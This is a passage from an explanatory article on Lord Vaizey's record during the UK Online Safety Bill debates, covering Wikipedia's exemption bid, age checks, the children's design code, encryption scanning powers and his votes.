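Moylan and Allan tried again to exempt Wikipedia at Report stage on 6 July, in a debate in which Vaizey did not speak. LBC's *Wikipedia could shut down in UK after online safety law passes* (2023) describes their proposals, which were more careful than Amendment 9. Allan's would have covered only non-commercial sites that provided public information, posed minimal risk and gave users limited ways to interact. Moylan's would have let Ofcom withdraw an exemption. Together they addressed most of Parkinson's objections to Amendment 9. He still refused,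 saying he did not expect the requirements for Wikipedia to be "unduly burdensome". He also would not promise that it would stay out of Category 1, because that would give the site "carte blanche" and nobody knew how it might change.

The Act treats small services much as the government had intended. They have no general exemption, but they can do less than a large company if their size and risks justify it, and they avoid the extra duties of Category 1, the top tier. Other critics thought this approach too lenient. Woods, Perrin and Walsh (2023), in *Bringing small high-harm platforms into the Online Safety Bill*, warned that the categories did not address the risks from small but very harmful platforms. Parliament then changed the Bill so that ministers could put a service in Category 1 because of its functionality, whatever its size, but ministers still set a minimum number of users in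 the 2025 regulations.

### Wikimedia's court case

Those regulations revived the argument about Wikipedia. A service, whether a social network or an encyclopaedia, enters Category 1 if it has more than 34 million monthly users in the UK and a system that recommends content. The threshold falls to 7 million if users can also forward or share posts with one another.

The Wikimedia Foundation and an anonymous contributor known as BLN asked the High Court to rule that ministers had acted unlawfully in making this part of the regulations. 11KBW (2025), a set of barristers' chambers, described the claim as one of the first about the Act. The Foundation brought it before Ofcom had placed Wikipedia in the top tier, Category 1. According to The Record's *Wikipedia's operator loses challenge to UK Online Safety Act rules*, the Foundation argued that Category 1 duties would endanger its volunteers'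 privacy and safety, expose the encyclopaedia to manipulation and vandalism, and divert money from improving it. It objected to user verification, among other duties, as Moylan and Vaizey had two years earlier.

The court dismissed the claim on 11 August 2025. Wikimedia UK (2025), the movement's British charity, took some comfort from the judge's recognition that public-interest sites needed protection. According to The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, the judgment did not give ministers and Ofcom "a green light" to significantly impede Wikipedia's operations. If the rules had that effect, ministers might have to consider amending them or exempting some kinds of service. The Foundation announced on 12 September that it would not appeal, according to PPC Land's *Wikipedia escapes Category 1 status but stays on Ofcom watch list*.

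On 10 July 2026 the Foundation learned that Wikipedia was not currently a Category 1 service, though this could change. The question went to Ofcom, as Vaizey had expected, and Wikipedia still faces the uncertainty that Moylan wanted Parliament to remove. It must also still meet the basic duties on illegal content and children's safety, from which Amendment 9 would have exempted it.

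## Children's safety, age checks and encryption

Wikipedia's remaining duties towards children come from a part of the Bill that Vaizey said he wanted to strengthen. On 1 February 2023 he promised to "fully support" Lord Bethell on age verification and Baroness Kidron "with her amendment". Within three months he added his name to an amendment that would have deleted the Bill's main duty to keep pornography and similar material away from children.

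### The promises to Bethell and Kidron

Bethell, a Conservative former health minister, wanted pornography sites to check ages as strictly as a Soho strip club does at the door. The Bill required sites that published their own pornography to ensure that children could not "normally" encounter it, but mentioned age verification only as an example of how to do so. In his speech, Bethell called this a "vague power" that would start a long negotiation with the industry. He said he would try to replace that part of the Bill with Part 3 of the Digital Economy Act 2017 if ministers would not tighten it.

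Vaizey did not mention that ministers had introduced that Act as a bill in July 2016, during his last days in office. Part 3 would have made commercial pornography sites verify their users' ages, but the government abandoned the scheme in 2019.

Kidron asked for much more, and warned ministers that her amendments were not probing ones. In her speech, published in Parallel Parliament, she called for quality control of every age-assurance system, so that the checks would work and protect privacy. She wanted the Bill to list the harms that services had to assess, including those from contact with other people, from their conduct, and from commercial design, such as recommendation loops. She also wanted coroners and bereaved parents to have access to data relevant to a child's death.

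Vaizey referred to a single amendment without saying which. He most likely meant the one on coroners, which he had singled out for praise in April. That amendment was more substantial than his term "micro-tweaking" suggests. Under the text in UK Parliament's *Tenth Marshalled List of Amendments*, a coroner or close relative could have asked Ofcom, after a child's death, to obtain a company's records of what the child had seen, how its algorithms had shown it to them, and whether they had paused on it or shared it. Ofcom could also have made the company name a senior manager to answer to the coroner, and a manager who failed to take reasonable steps could have faced up to 51 weeks in prison. At the time, the maximum fine for ignoring a coroner's notice was £1,000.

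The government gave way on the main point. The Molly Rose Foundation's *OSB Amendment Will Allow Access To Data For Bereaved Families* called the change "an encouraging concession". Lord Parkinson presented the government's amendments on 10 July and, as Parallel Parliament records, thanked the families of five children who had died. Under the Act, Ofcom can demand such information to help a coroner, and the largest services must explain to parents how to request a dead child's data. If a service refuses, parents still depend on the coroner and Ofcom to compel an answer.

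By April, Kidron and Bethell had joined forces on age checks. The children's charity Barnardo's describes their package of amendments in its *Online Safety Briefing* (2023). The package would have required robust age verification for pornography and set out the harms to children in the Bill itself. The other sponsors were Lord Stevenson of Balmacara and the Bishop of Oxford. Vaizey is not listed, but the Lords normally prints no more than four names on an amendment, so this is weak evidence that he had changed his mind. He did not speak when the House debated the amendments on 23 May. The Bishop called them "vital to this Bill" in that debate, according to UK Parliament.

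### Amendment 26

In Amendment 26, Moylan and Vaizey proposed removing clause 11(3), which set out duties to protect children on user-to-user services. Services had to take proportionate steps to keep children of every age from encountering primary priority content, such as pornography or posts promoting suicide, "for example" by age verification. They also had to take proportionate steps to protect the age groups at risk from other harmful content.

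According to the explanatory note in UK Parliament's amendment paper, however, the amendment removed "requirements for age-verification of all users (adult and minors alike)" before they used search engines and user-to-user services. The subsection contained no such requirement. Separate clauses covered search engines, and a social network could comply by another proportionate method, such as keeping pornography off its site. The words "for example" in the subsection left that choice open. The government later removed those words, in an amendment that UK Parliament lists, as part of making age checks compulsory.

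The drawback described in the note is real, because a site cannot find out which of its users are children without also checking the adults. Any site that chose age verification would have had to check every user. But the amendment did far more than remove that drawback, because it deleted the duty along with the example. Services would still have had to "mitigate and manage" harm to children, as the note says, but would no longer have had a specific duty to stop children from seeing pornography.

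Amendment 26 would have removed the clause 11 duty from the sites that Bethell most wanted to reach. Clause 11 was in Part 3 of the Bill, on user-to-user services. Most of the biggest pornography sites were not in Part 5, which covered sites that publish their own pornography. Bethell told the Committee that Pornhub and Xvideos came under Part 3. So did Twitter, where, according to research by the Children's Commissioner, young people were most likely to have seen pornography. The amendment is consistent with Vaizey's promise to Bethell only in a narrow sense, because his threat in February concerned Part 5, and a peer could want strict checks on specialist sites and more freedom for everyone else.

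Bethell nevertheless answered Moylan gently on 25 April. He said nobody wanted age checks for the entire internet, only for dangerous content, and that he "completely" agreed with Moylan on that. Bethell's own account of the clause was also wrong, because he said it dealt with child abuse and fraud, which are illegal and fell under a different clause. Baroness Benjamin, a Liberal Democrat and a vice-president of Barnardo's, opposed the amendment outright. She cited the charity's evidence that children as young as seven come across pornography, often by accident.

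As a probing amendment, this was a fair way to ask which ordinary websites would have to check ages, but enacting it would have broken Vaizey's promise. He never spoke to it, so it is unclear from his signature alone whether he wanted to change the law or only to raise the question.

### How the age checks have worked

The government moved towards Bethell's position at Report, with amendments that required services to use age verification or age estimation, which judges a person's likely age from something such as a photograph of their face. The method had to be "highly effective", according to UK Parliament's amendment paper. In Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2023), Bethell welcomed the changes as "a thoughtful and fulsome answer" to peers' concerns. He had also tabled an addition that would have required services of any size to keep children from pornography. This was hard to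 reconcile with Vaizey's Amendment 9, which would have exempted small firms from the Bill altogether.

The Act requires any user-to-user service that identifies primary priority content on its site to use highly effective age checks, unless its terms ban that kind of content for all users. This requirement took effect on 25 July 2025, 21 months after Royal Assent, whereas Bethell had asked for six months. Pornography sites and some social networks started to ask British users for a facial scan, a bank card or an identity document.

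Harding had already described the obvious way round the checks, a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country. She told the House on 2 May 2023 that she had looked for pornography in the app store on her 17-year-old daughter's phone and found VPN apps at the top of the list. Within days of the checks starting, VPN apps led the British download charts. The downloads do not show how many of the new users were children, because adults who disliked handing over their identity documents also had a reason to want a VPN.

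Moylan had objected in the same debate that blocking VPNs would put Britain in the position of China, where clever people get round the barriers anyway. On 21 January 2026, however, the Lords voted by 207 to 159 for action to prohibit the provision of VPN services to children, according to UK Parliament's *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Bill* (2026).

Ofcom has fined companies whose sites did not comply, including the pornography company AVS Group, which it fined £1 million in December 2025. Aylo, which owns Pornhub, introduced age checks but closed the site to new British users in February 2026, complaining that people were moving to sites that ignored the law. The checks have also created a new privacy risk. The chat platform Discord disclosed in October 2025 that hackers might have obtained ID photographs of about 70,000 users from a contractor that handled appeals about age.

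The system probably gives the most protection to the young children Benjamin described, who find pornography by accident and are unlikely to install a VPN to get back to it. It does much less to stop a determined 16-year-old.

### The speech of 2 May: functionality and the design code

Vaizey's last speech on the Bill was short and good-humoured. He called Moylan "the bungee jumper in our ravine" and wished Kidron a happy birthday. He said he supported the amendments under debate "in principle".

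Several of the amendments, led by Lord Russell of Liverpool, aimed to make services responsible for their functionality as well as their content. One would have required services to reduce harm to children in general, while the Bill's wording covered only harm "presented by content". Another would have removed a line that limited the duties to content itself and excluded how a service spread it. The distinction matters because a feed that sends a teenager hundreds of posts about dieting may do a great deal of damage, even if a single post would do little. A feature that lets strangers message children can also be dangerous without any harmful post.

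Vaizey agreed that the Bill should not focus "solely on content", because "functionality leads to dangerous content". He added that regulation should cover the design of websites. His reasoning was narrower than Kidron's or Harding's, because it implied that the law's aim was still to control content. Harding argued that the way platforms "suck us in" was itself part of the harm.

His main question was about the age-appropriate design code, which he called a victory for Kidron. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, wrote the code under the Data Protection Act 2018, and companies had to follow it from September 2021. Its 15 standards apply to online services that under-18s are likely to use. Among other things, these services must put the child's best interests first, set privacy to high by default, switch off location tracking and profiling unless there is a good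 reason for them, and avoid nudging children to give up more data. A service must either establish its users' ages as reliably as the risks require or give everyone the protections meant for children.

The Bill covered some of the same issues under a different regulator, and Vaizey did not want a "confetti of regulations" that overlapped or contradicted each other. His worry was sensible. For example, an age check that satisfies Ofcom may collect more personal data than the Information Commissioner would like. The Act kept both regimes. It requires Ofcom to consult the Commissioner on its codes of practice, which helps, but companies still have to follow two sets of rules.

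Lord Vaizey gave TikTok as his example of the design code's success. He said its algorithms could to some extent detect children under 13, and that he knew "anecdotally" of such children losing their accounts, which he thought was a direct result of the code. The evidence for this was thin, and TikTok's own terms already set a minimum age of 13. Four weeks before he spoke, the Information Commissioner had fined the company £12.7 million for misusing children's data. The Commissioner estimated that up to 1.4 million British children under 13 were using the app in 2020. Those failings show that a minimum age achieves little when a company does not enforce it, but they do not prove that the code failed, because they dated from before companies had to follow it.

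Harding wanted Ofcom's codes on child safety to be mandatory, so that companies could not choose "alternative measures". In the same debate, she cited the design code and the code on special educational needs as precedents. She argued that binding codes would also spare Ofcom the work of judging each company's alternative.

The precedent is weaker than she suggested. Under the 2018 Act, a breach of the design code does not by itself make a company liable, although the Commissioner and the courts must take the code into account. Vaizey's general support covered Harding's amendments too, but he did not mention mandatory codes, and his trust in Ofcom's discretion suggests he did not favour them. The Online Safety Act, as passed, let companies comply by means other than those set out in the codes.

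On 10 July, Kidron put her amendment on functionality to a vote. It would have made services assess features and behaviours "that are harmful to children", regardless of content. The Lords passed it by 240 votes to 168, against the government's wishes. UK Parliament's division list shows only five Conservatives in favour, including Bethell and Harding. It lists Moylan among those against, and no vote is recorded for Vaizey.

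The Commons did not keep Kidron's wording. The Act requires services to assess how their functionalities help harmful content to spread, and how features such as autoplay affect how much time children spend on the service. The Act is closer to Vaizey's formula than to Kidron's, because most of the duties still depend on identifying harmful content.

### Encryption

Clause 110 let Ofcom order a service to use approved technology to find child sexual abuse material, in private messages as well as public posts. Ofcom could also order a company to try to develop such technology. For terrorist material, the power applied only to public posts.

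The difficulty was end-to-end encryption, which WhatsApp and Signal use so that only the sender and recipient can read a message. This prevents the companies from scanning messages for abuse images. One proposed solution was software on the user's phone that would compare each image with a database of known abuse images before encrypting it. Child protection groups argued that encryption must not give abusers a safe place to trade pictures. Opponents replied that the software would search everybody's messages and sometimes wrongly flag innocent people, and that a future government could use it to search for other material. WhatsApp and Signal said they would rather lose the British market than weaken their encryption.

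Peers tabled several amendments to the clause in Committee. Moylan's would have prohibited any order that required a company to weaken or remove end-to-end encryption. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, wanted a judge to approve each order. Stevenson and Baroness Stowell asked whether Ofcom would first have to comply with surveillance law. Lord Curry of Kirkharle, by contrast, wanted to oblige Ofcom to act whenever an order was necessary and proportionate. Vaizey signed none of these amendments, although Moylan was his usual partner, and he did not mention encryption in any of his three speeches.

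In July the government amended the Bill to require Ofcom to obtain a report from an independent expert before issuing an order. On 6 September Parkinson told the House that Ofcom could not require scanning unless it was technically feasible and the technology met minimum standards of accuracy. His statement explained how the power would work, although some newspapers reported it as a retreat. The power stayed in the Bill and is now in section 121 of the Act. Ofcom began to consult on the accuracy standards in December 2024.

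Vaizey cast one vote on the subject. On 19 July Lord Allan of Hallam proposed that the Information Commissioner should review these orders, and the House rejected the proposal by 178 votes to 70. UK Parliament lists Vaizey among the 178. No Conservative voted for the proposal. Even Lord Strathcarron, who had signed the amendment that would have required a judge's approval, voted against it, so a Conservative peer's vote that day is poor evidence of that peer's view of encryption.

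### His votes in July 2023

Two further lists, UK Parliament's for 12 July and for the first vote on 19 July, add to his record at Report stage.

| Date | Proposal | Result | Vaizey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July | Kidron: assess features that harm children | Carried, 240 to 168 | No vote |
| 12 July | Baroness Merron: review the offences on animal torture content | Carried, 211 to 171 | Against |
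| 19 July | Baroness Morgan of Cotes: let ministers place small but risky services in Category 1 | Carried, 196 to 183 | No vote |
| 19 July | Allan: Information Commissioner to review scanning orders | Defeated, 70 to 178 | Against |

Vaizey supported the government both times he voted. The two votes he missed were about functionality and risk, where the government's position was hardest to reconcile with what he had said on 2 May. He may have abstained deliberately or just been elsewhere. Morgan won by 13 votes, and Vaizey's vote would not have changed any of the results.

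### Children and social media since the Act

By 2026 the argument had moved from what children see on social media to whether they should have accounts. On 21 January the Lords voted by 261 to 150 for an amendment from Lord Nash, a Conservative, to ban social media for under-16s. UK Parliament records 170 Conservatives in favour, with the party's whips as tellers, but that total does not show how Vaizey voted.

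The Lords kept insisting, and on 27 April they defeated the government again, by 316 votes to 165, according to UK Parliament. Ministers then committed to restricting under-16s' access by age or by functionality. In Parallel Parliament's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill Debate* (2026), Nash welcomed the commitment's focus on addictive features, harmful material driven by algorithms, and "stranger pairing". Kidron and Harding had raised much the same concerns in 2023.

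The government announced a full ban on 15 June, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026). *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027* (Self, 2026) describes plans under which under-16s will lose the right to hold accounts on most platforms from 26 May 2027, and platforms will have to enforce this with "highly-effective age checks". Vaizey's 2023 speeches do not commit him for or against such a ban. He supported age checks for pornography and rules on how platforms design their services, but he never proposed keeping children off a whole platform, and he spoke approvingly of TikTok's efforts to detect under-13s.
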